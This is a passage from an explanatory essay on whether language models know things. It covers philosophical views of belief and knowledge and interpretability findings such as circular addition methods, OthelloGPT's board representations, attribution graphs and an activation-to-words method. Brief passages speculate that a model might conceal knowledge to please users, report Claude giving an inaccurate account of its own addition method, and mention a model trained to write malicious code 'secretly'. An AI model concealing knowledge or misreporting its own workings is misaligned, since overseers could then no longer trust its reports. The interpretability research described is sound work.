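Grzankowski, Downes and Forber add that calling a model a token predictor doesn't explain what it is good at. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. To explain that difference, we have to look at what each model has learned about how words and sentences fit together.

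This gives deflationists a good reason to drop the word "just", but it doesn't show that the baseball model knows anything about baseball. A printed quiz book also exists to provide answers, but nobody thinks it knows them.

### Shanahan's encyclopedia

People often cite Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) in defence of the deflationist view. Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, wrote that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He calls a model bare when it lacks the software that turns it into a chatbot.

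In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Shanahan argues that only Bob knows this in the full sense. Bob understands that Alice is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check it against a map. The bare model only has information about which words are likely to come next. Shanahan compares this to knowing the word order of the nursery rhyme "Twinkle, twinkle, little star". Someone may know that "little" comes after "twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that they know that twinkle twinkle little.

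The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word is different from knowing a fact, but it doesn't rule out a system doing both. "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state anything, so there is no fact to know. When a sentence is about which country is south of Rwanda, a system might predict the right word because it has learned that fact.

Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) wrote that readers had more than once mistaken him for a reductionist. He wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. He was asking when words like "belief" are appropriate, and hadn't meant to say what language models ultimately are. He had also written in the original paper that systems based on language models might one day deserve such words, though people who quote its sentence about sequence prediction often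 leave this out.

Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system can do more. A bare model does nothing on its own. A chatbot can hold a conversation, but it can't look in a pot to check for water. The word fits better for models that process images, search the web or run code, and better still for one that controls a robot. All of these systems multiply matrices, so on his view matrix multiplication can't determine whether a system has beliefs.

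Shanahan also accepts that a bare model can encode knowledge in the way that an encyclopedia does. Hidden knowledge, as defined earlier, depends on what a model encodes, not on whether it has beliefs. An encyclopedia can contain a fact that no reader has found, even though it doesn't know or believe anything. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B can store passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that it will practically never write. So even if deflationists are right that a model never literally knows anything, it can still contain information that nobody has found.

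### Trained and untrained models

"It only multiplies matrices" is as true of microgpt before training, when its weights are random, as after. So we can't use it to determine whether a model has learned anything, let alone whether what it learned counts as knowledge.

Arguing in the other direction is just as misleading. Defenders of language models sometimes point out that brains are only cells sending signals. This answers the claim that a system with simple parts can't know anything, but it doesn't show that any particular system does. Someone who has never heard of Burundi also has a brain full of cells sending signals. Correctly describing what a system does at a higher level isn't enough either. A pocket calculator adds, but few people would say it knows that 7 + 5 is 12.

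Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues suggest that when people naturally describe a chatbot as knowing or believing something, we should accept this until there is evidence against it. They mean "know" and "believe" in a fairly undemanding sense, and they are more cautious about consciousness. But people also attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and post-training rewards modern chatbots for replies that people like. A chatbot may therefore sound knowledgeable whether or not it is, so sounding knowledgeable is weak evidence of knowledge.

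Millière and Buckner argue that researchers often can't tell what a model can do from its architecture, size, training data and objective, and that they have to test how the trained model behaves and experiment on what happens inside it.

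## What would a model have to be like to know something?

A geography book contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A search engine finds a web page containing the same sentence by using an index, which records the pages each word appears on. A language model produces the sentence when a user asks for the capital of France. Hardly anyone thinks the book or the index knows what the capital is, but people disagree about the model, partly because they have different ideas about what knowledge requires.

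The least demanding relation to a fact is *storing* it. Something stores a fact if someone can get the fact out of it, as they can with the book, the index and the model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

*Representing* a fact means having a state that stands for it and can be true or false. A printed sentence stands for a fact to its readers, but the book doesn't use the sentence. Philosophers who ask whether a model represents a fact usually want to know whether the model itself uses the state.

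*Believing* a fact also means taking it to be true. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it's false, but there is something wrong with believing it.

Knowing something usually requires a belief that is true, and not just by luck. Someone who names the capital of France by picking Paris at random from a list has the right answer but doesn't know it.

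### Does the model use what it stores?

*Representationalists*, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet all of them.

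One condition is that a state inside the model carries information about the world. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. But a probe's output can also depend on what the probe itself learned in training. Suppose a probe for capitals detects only that a question is about France, and has learned to match France with Paris. It will output "Paris" even if the model has no state that represents the capital.

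That is why the state must also affect what the model does. Researchers can test this by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes. After "I ate these", for example, a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the activations that seem to represent the plural, "apple" should become more likely.

The states should also mirror the structure of what they represent, as a map does. For example, the difference between the vectors for Paris and France resembles the difference between those for Tokyo and Japan. Finally, selection should have produced the states. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because toads with that state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar role to evolution, even though gradient descent doesn't change the weights at random.

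Finally, the states should take part in something like ordinary reasoning. The evidence on this is mixed, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention the reversal curse as one of several failures. They also concede that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of the five conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a much higher degree. If a vacuum cleaner can meet even some of the conditions to some degree, representing something must be a long way from knowing it.

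Nobody could settle these questions from the code, because both versions of the France and Italy model run on the same code. A model's answers aren't enough either, since an index can also return "Paris". Researchers would need to have the weights, run the model, and experiment on its activations.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what researchers should look for inside a model. They want to find a state that marks sentences as true or false, and they propose four standards for it, which a state can meet to different degrees:

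| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and is mostly right about other facts the model should have learned. |
| Coherence | It marks "Paris is not the capital of France" as false, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the result. |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for capitals, numbers and any other subject. |
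| Use | The model relies on it in working out what to write. |

Accuracy alone isn't enough, as an earlier experiment showed. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were good at telling true statements from false ones, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". None of their statements contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something other than truth that went along with it in the original statements.

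Researchers can easily include negations in the test, but other confusions are harder to remove. They can only score a probe on statements whose truth they already know, and most people also believe the true ones. A probe that detects what most people believe would therefore score very well. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden knowledge, because the most interesting cases are when the model has information most people lack.

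Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't mark both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. But widely held opinions can also be coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein want all four standards applied together.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on a model. An economist can offer a person a choice between a dollar if Paris is the capital of France and a dollar if Lyon is, and see which bet she takes, but a language model has no use for a dollar. Researchers can, however, examine and change every number in a model, which they can't do with a person. Whether any model meets the four standards is therefore a question about its weights and activations, and Herrmann and Levinstein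 accept that the answer may be no.

### Does calling it a belief help us predict the model?

Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, defend *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, we don't need to look inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation of this kind makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. For example, supposing that a woman wants coffee helps us predict that she will buy a cup and probably won't want a sixth. Supposing that an apple falls because it wants to doesn't help us predict when it will fall, since we have no other way to tell when it wants to.

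If we suppose that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, we can predict that it will also give the right answer in German, place the French parliament in Paris and correct a quiz that gives the answer as Lyon. Working this out from billions of weights would be far harder. Supposing that the geography book believes the same thing tells us only that the sentence is in it. We don't need to suppose that the index believes anything, because we can predict what it returns by checking which pages contain the search terms.

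Attributing a belief to a model can be useful even when the model has made something up. If it says without evidence that a professor named Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably also say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting each other, attributing the belief would no longer help us predict them, and an interpretationist would stop doing so.

On this view, whether a model believes something depends on its behaviour, and its weights matter only because they produce that behaviour. A model could still have a belief that its ordinary answers don't show, as long as the belief explained its responses to less common prompts. But a fact that made no difference to its behaviour under any circumstances wouldn't be a belief, even if a probe could find it.

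Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models act as beliefs and desires require. They think the most serious difficulty is that a small change to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Someone who thinks models have beliefs might reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that what it says differs from what it believes. If the second reply is right, inconsistent answers could be a sign that the model is concealing knowledge, not that it believes nothing.

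Coding agents, language models that write and test software over many steps, seem to provide better evidence. They make a plan, follow it and change it when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agents' goals come from the user's instructions and that each session starts with no memory of the last, though some products save notes.

### What turns a true belief into knowledge?

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. The last column of the table gives the evidence each condition seems to call for.

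| Definition | A model knows that Paris is the capital of France if… | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | it is more confident in Paris than in other cities, accepts everything that follows from this and believes nothing that contradicts it | Behaviour, over many related questions |
| Justified true belief (the traditional view) | it is confident in Paris, and it or its researchers can give a reason for the answer | Behaviour, if the model's own explanation is enough; otherwise the weights or training data |
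| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the fact is in its "knowledge bank" | The weights, if anyone can find such a bank |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | it reached the answer because it was aiming at the truth | The weights and the training procedure |
| Useful belief (Austin) | believing it helps the model get related facts right | Behaviour |

Most research uses a simpler test, which counts a fact as known if the model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of France is". An index could pass this test by finding a page with the same words. A model may also complete one sentence about Germany with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg", so a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge under any of the five definitions.

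Sartwell's definition has the opposite problem. Nobody accepts everything that follows from their beliefs, so taken literally, this condition would mean that people don't know anything either. Austin's definition asks only about relevant facts, and Fierro and colleagues point out that some researchers already test for this. When these researchers edit a model so that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for a different team, they check whether the edit also changes his league and the country where he lives.

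The definitions also differ on lucky answers. Suppose a model has no information about capitals and, when asked for a country's capital, always names the city its training text mentions most often for that country. It would probably say Paris for France, but Sydney for Australia, whose capital is Canberra. Its belief about France is true, and it might even be able to give a reason for it, but it is right only because France's capital happens to be the country's most mentioned city.

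The philosopher Edmund Gettier made this kind of case famous in 1963. In one version, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. We could ask the model about Australia or look inside it for the method it uses. Researchers measuring hidden knowledge have used a narrower definition, based on whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones.

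### Does the training have to aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. A false belief is defective, but a false representation that helped such a model predict its training data would be doing what training selected it to do. They think post-training can change this, because people can reward a model for truthful answers, and truth then becomes part of the function of its internal states.

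If this is right, two models could be in the same internal state and only one of them would have a belief, because their developers trained them differently. To tell which one, we would need to know how each was trained as well as its weights. But if people can have beliefs even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants, it isn't clear why a model would need rewards for truthfulness to have them. Post-training also doesn't reward truth directly, since the people who rate answers can only reward the ones that seem true to them.

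### Is a language model a kind of library?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of this view in which models, like books and indexes, have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can explain how a model's sentences mean something even when nobody has written them before. New sentences seem to be a problem for the view because a photocopy of a page means something only because its author meant something, and a new sentence isn't a copy of anything an author wrote. But a simple program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with "Plato". The new sentence would be false, but it would still mean something, because its words and structure come from text that people wrote. A language model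 also makes new sentences from text that people wrote, in a far more complicated way.

They think new names are a harder problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the committee behind the Reign of Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training data. A book or an index can't introduce a new name like this.

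A defender of the library view could say that the name gets its reference from the user who wrote the prompt. But if a random program had produced the same prompt, the model could have written the same text, and the name would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well. The defender could instead say that readers supply the reference, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that a sentence the wind happened to form in the sand would then seem to have a meaning too. If models have intentions, there is no problem, because a model could introduce a name the way people do, by intending it to refer to someone.

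Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, but they have some sympathy for the view that the invented names mean nothing. The example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a description that fits Robespierre doesn't show that anything in the model stood for him while it was writing. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find out.

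### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's outputs have even the meaning that the library view allows. They argue that words mean something only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have them. "Paris" can refer to the French capital, a city in Texas or a prince of Troy. When a person uses the name, her intention determines which one she means. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines what its "Paris" refers to, and "Paris is the capital of France" has no meaning when the model writes it.

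They deny that models have such intentions partly on the grounds that a model encodes an ambiguous word the same way whatever it means. This is true of the token table but not of the later layers, where attention gives "Paris" a different vector after a mention of Helen of Troy than after a mention of France. The model can therefore distinguish the two meanings, though this doesn't prove that it intends anything.

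They have a better argument. If a community wrote exactly the same texts as English speakers but meant something completely different by them, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. So the weights can't determine what the model's words mean.

*Externalists* in the philosophy of language can accept this, because they think meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's word "Paris" can refer to Paris because the people who wrote its training text used the word for that city. On this view, someone who had only the weights would miss part of what makes the model's answer about Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.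 That person isn't using the name to refer to the emperor.

They don't deny that people can learn from a chatbot. Readers treat its text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". A user can learn in this way that Paris is the capital of France. A researcher could also learn a fact that appeared in a model's activations but never in its answers, whether or not the model meant anything by it.

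### Knowledge in degrees

Some philosophers prefer to ask how much a model understands, rather than whether it understands at all. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it has formed internal features for things like Paris and capital cities. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it keeps track of how these things happen to be connected, for example that Paris is the capital of France. It has *principled* understanding if it has found a compact method that connects many facts, instead of memorising each one. There is much more scope for this in addition than in capital cities, which no rule generates. A model with a general method for adding understands addition better than one that has memorised a table of sums.

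Yildirim and Paul, in *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), also treat knowledge as a matter of degree. They accept that a model has *instrumental* knowledge, gained by predicting words, and ask to what extent this includes a structured model of the world like the ones people use. A model may need only the connection between two names to complete a sentence about the capital of France, but planning a train journey from Marseille to Paris would be easier if it represented where the cities are and how the railways connect them. On both accounts, researchers have to find out what the trained model has learned, and the answer may differ by subject.

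### How much of this is about the word?

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model does and everything researchers have found inside it, and still disagree about whether it knows that Paris is the capital of France. One might think knowledge requires intentions, while the other thinks it requires only a true representation that the model uses. Their disagreement is about what "know" means, so more experiments wouldn't settle it.

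Other parts of the dispute are about the model. Researchers can test whether it has a state that represents Paris as the capital of France, whether that state affects its answers, and whether those answers stay consistent when they ask the question in different ways.

Readers who think models never know anything can replace "hidden knowledge" with "hidden information", but they still have to ask whether a model holds information that its answers don't reveal.

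## What have researchers found inside trained models that nobody wrote?

Researchers find out what a model represents mainly by reading its activations with a probe or by editing them to see whether its answers change, though both methods can give misleading results.

### Reading activations

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has information about which continent a city is in. They run the model on thousands of city names, save the activations from one layer, and label each city's activations with its continent. Then they train a probe to predict the continent from the activations and test it on other cities. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. If the probe does well on the new cities, the activations contain information about continents.

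This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to x without erasing what was there, so x can carry a lot of information that later layers ignore. A probe could probably detect from x whether the current word is capitalized, even when that doesn't affect the answer.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check whether a probe has learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, which the model couldn't have learned, and trained a probe to predict these labels. A probe that succeeds can memorise answers, so its success on a real task is weak evidence about the model. On the real task of identifying parts of speech, a small neural network probe and a linear probe both got about 97% right. On the random labels, the neural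 network still got over 90% right, but the linear probe got only about 71%. The linear probe's success on the real task is therefore better evidence about the model.

### Changing activations

Researchers call an edit to a running model's activations a *causal intervention*. Ablation removes activations by setting them to zero or to their average. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another input. For example, researchers might save the activations from a question about the capital of France and insert them while the model processes the same question about Italy. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activations affect its answer.

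Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change will damage almost any model, and a damaged model gives different answers. An intervention is much better evidence when researchers predict the new answer, as with Paris, than when the answer merely changes.

### Addition on a circle

Two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, tried to find out how many example sums a model has to see before it can add new pairs of numbers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, their models only memorised the examples at first. Then the pair accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found that the models could add. They called this sudden improvement *grokking*.

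Neel Nanda, who later criticised the "black box" letter, worked out what one such model had learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which uses the numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 after 112. Hours on a clock also start again, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In addition modulo 113, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

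The researchers trained the model on 30% of all possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They found that it had learned to place the numbers on circles and to add by rotating. It used five main circles. On one of them, counting from 0 to 113 goes round 14 times, so the angle for a number n is:

```
angle(n) = 360° × 14 × n / 113
```

After subtracting full turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. Together they make 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, and that is the angle for 17. The model doesn't store the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines, and it combines them as in the formulas that students learn in trigonometry:

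```
cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B
           = (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884)
           = 0.786
```

This is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The model then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. For the right answer, the difference is zero, so the score is 1, the highest possible value.

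One circle isn't enough, because 25 is only 3.2° from 17 on this one and scores 0.998. The other circles go round 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and they put 25 in different places. If all five counted equally, the scores for three possible answers would be:

| Answer | 14 turns | 35 turns | 41 turns | 42 turns | 52 turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
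| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nobody wrote this method into the program, and the training data contained only sums and their answers. Researchers found evidence for the method by reading the model's weights and by intervening on the model. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five circles from the logits, the model performed clearly worse. When they removed everything except the five circles, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been hurting its performance.

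The researchers also tracked when the method appeared. The model first memorised its training examples. The circular method then formed in the weights between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the model's loss on new sums stayed flat. That loss fell only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who judged the model by its answers after 9,000 passes would have missed a method that was already largely in place.

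### How clean is this result?

This model has fewer than a quarter of a million weights and does only one task, so it is about as easy to understand as a trained transformer gets. Even so, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that Nanda couldn't isolate the step where the model carries out the trigonometric formula. The model's neurons contain the right results, but it is less clear exactly how the model multiplies the sines and cosines.

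Other models learn the same task differently. Zhong and colleagues found that some one-layer transformers use another method, which they named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can learn modular addition without the trigonometric formulas. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a network that produces images. So the similarity of two programs doesn't reliably show whether they will end up with the same method.

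Multiplication was harder to explain. Small transformers can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers looked for circles like those used in addition, they found a mixture of all possible frequencies. This suggested a different and messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had been using the wrong mathematics, and that the model turns multiplication into addition first. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

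```
3¹ = 3,  3² = 2,  3³ = 6,  3⁴ = 4,  3⁵ = 5,  3⁶ = 1   (modulo 7)
```

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3, 3² and 3³, and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 12 minus 7 is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the same kind of circles appeared. Earlier researchers could have inspected every weight and activation of such a model and still missed its method.

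### A board that the model never saw

In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues published a similar finding about the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. Each square was a token, and nothing in the data described the board, the discs or the rules.

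After the model trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can hardly explain this, because when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model still almost always predicted legal moves in those games.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly, but small neural networks got only 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on a model with random weights, so the probes weren't simply working out the board themselves. The researchers also changed the activations to flip a single disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged.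 The model's predictions therefore depended on the states the probes had found.

The earlier linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to detect the wrong thing, whether each disc was black or white. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these got about 99% of squares right. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful to it than black and white.

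*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the model tracks the board with many narrow rules, each covering a few squares and a particular pattern of moves, rather than with one general rule for flipping discs. This doesn't undermine the earlier finding that the model represents the board, but the model may do so in a way no programmer would choose.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Large language models also learn to add, because their training text contains many sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models, each with 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% right.

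The helix on which these models place numbers, mentioned earlier, combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 works like this:

```
36 → 216°
59 → 324°
216° + 324° = 540° = 180° → a number ending in 5
```

On the circle that repeats every 100, the same sum comes to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle but 36° apart on the smaller one, so the smaller circle makes it easier to tell 95 from 94 or 96.

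To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and patched in activations for the original number. With the real activations, the logit for the original answer rose by up to 8.34 in GPT-J, the model they studied most closely. With activations calculated from the nine-term helix formula, it rose by up to 7.21, compared with up to 3.09 for a different nine-term formula. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses to add.

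They also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers don't know exactly how the model combines the two helices. They also think rotation could be one of several methods the models use, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in 2024 and claimed that the models rely on a collection of rules of thumb, with no definite algorithm.

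In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They found two parallel calculations. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and contains the equivalent of an addition-table entry, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

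When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which wasn't the method they had found inside it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add through a separate process. There is no evidence that the model had access to the real method and hid it, so the explanation isn't a lie in the ordinary sense. But it shows that asking a model how it does something is a poor way to find out.

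The two accounts of addition may be compatible, because a circle that repeats every 10 represents the last digit, which the addition table uses. But looking up an answer is different from rotating, and the two teams studied different models with different tools, so they may have found different methods.

The model also used the addition table where a reader would probably not have noticed an addition problem, such as in a list of academic references. The entry for 6 + 9 was active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

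### Tracing a single answer

To find such steps, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers. This network has 30 million *features*, values that are usually zero and often become active for something people can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a particular prompt, the researchers calculated which features influenced which others and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

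In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the graph described the imitation, the researchers checked it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because they could predict the new answer. The graph also showed a parallel, more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

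In another example, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. Changing these features there affected which word ended the line, but changing them at later tokens didn't. So although the model writes one token at a time, it had already selected possible endings. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or their method may have failed to detect the planning.

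Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where the method worked well. They say it gave them satisfying insight into "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their imitation of the model leaves errors they can't interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Some of their checks are weaker than they look because their interventions guarantee that certain features will change as the graph predicts, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's answers.

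### Bible verses and rupees

Transluce's finding about 9.9 and 9.11 came from a different method. For every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the lab's researchers collected the passages of text that activated it most strongly. There were too many neurons to describe by hand, so they trained another language model to write the descriptions (Choi, Huang et al., 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). On automatic tests, these were about as good as a human expert's.

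The descriptions let anyone search a model's activations in plain English, which is how the researchers found the connection with dates and Bible verses. A user's comment on *Introducing Transluce* describes another case. The user asked the same model how many times the letter "r" appears in "berry", and it answered zero. Some of the strongest activations had to do with currencies and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. This is better evidence than the question about 9.9 and 9.11, which had only two possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely when the model could give several wrong numbers. It is still a single example from one user.

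The descriptions also cover less than they seem to. If Anyone Builds It notes that knowing roughly what millions of neurons relate to is different from knowing everything about what one of them means. A neuron that is active for Bible verses may also be active for many other things, and its description doesn't explain what later layers do with the neuron's output.

### Words that the model doesn't write

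In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way to turn activations into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to x in a middle layer affects which tokens the model is likely to write, both immediately and later on. They calculated this effect for 1,000 different prompts and averaged the results into a single grid, J. Apart from a rescaling step, they then get the words as follows:

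```
scores for words = softmax(W_out · J · x)
```

The grid J takes the place of all the remaining layers. The highest-scoring words are the ones that this x would, on average, make the model more likely to write. The method isn't trained on labelled examples, so it avoids the problem of a probe that learns the answers itself. But the real layers do more than multiply by a single grid, and an average over 1,000 prompts may not describe what happens in any particular one.

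In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the method found words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers. "Halfway" and "done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the method found signs of a bug in a piece of code and the biological function of a protein from its sequence. It also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

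The researchers then suppressed the part of the activations that corresponds to such words. The model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the model uses these activations when it reasons.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. Two of that theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds before commenting on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Some of their questions led to changes in the report. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* did reproduce a small example on an open model.

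The method can't produce a complete list of what is in a model. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also found that most of the model's features lie outside the part it can put into words.

### Reverse-engineering their own models

Gyges observes that people normally reverse-engineer a machine because someone else built it and won't explain it. Nanda's team wrote the training program for their model, chose its data and had all its weights, but they still had to run experiments to find out how it adds. Anthropic was in the same position with Claude, and writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

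These cases count against premise 2 on its first two readings, since people who had the code, the data and the training procedure didn't know what methods their models had learned. A defender could reply that the widest reading survives, because researchers eventually found the methods by studying the weights and activations. That reply is reasonable for a model that only adds numbers modulo 113, but less convincing for a commercial model, where the same kind of access has so far produced partial explanations of selected answers. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the biggest problems in AI would require. That guess comes from people who campaign on the dangers of AI, but the researchers' own estimates don't suggest that the work is close to finished either.

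## If we have every weight, can we read off what the model knows?

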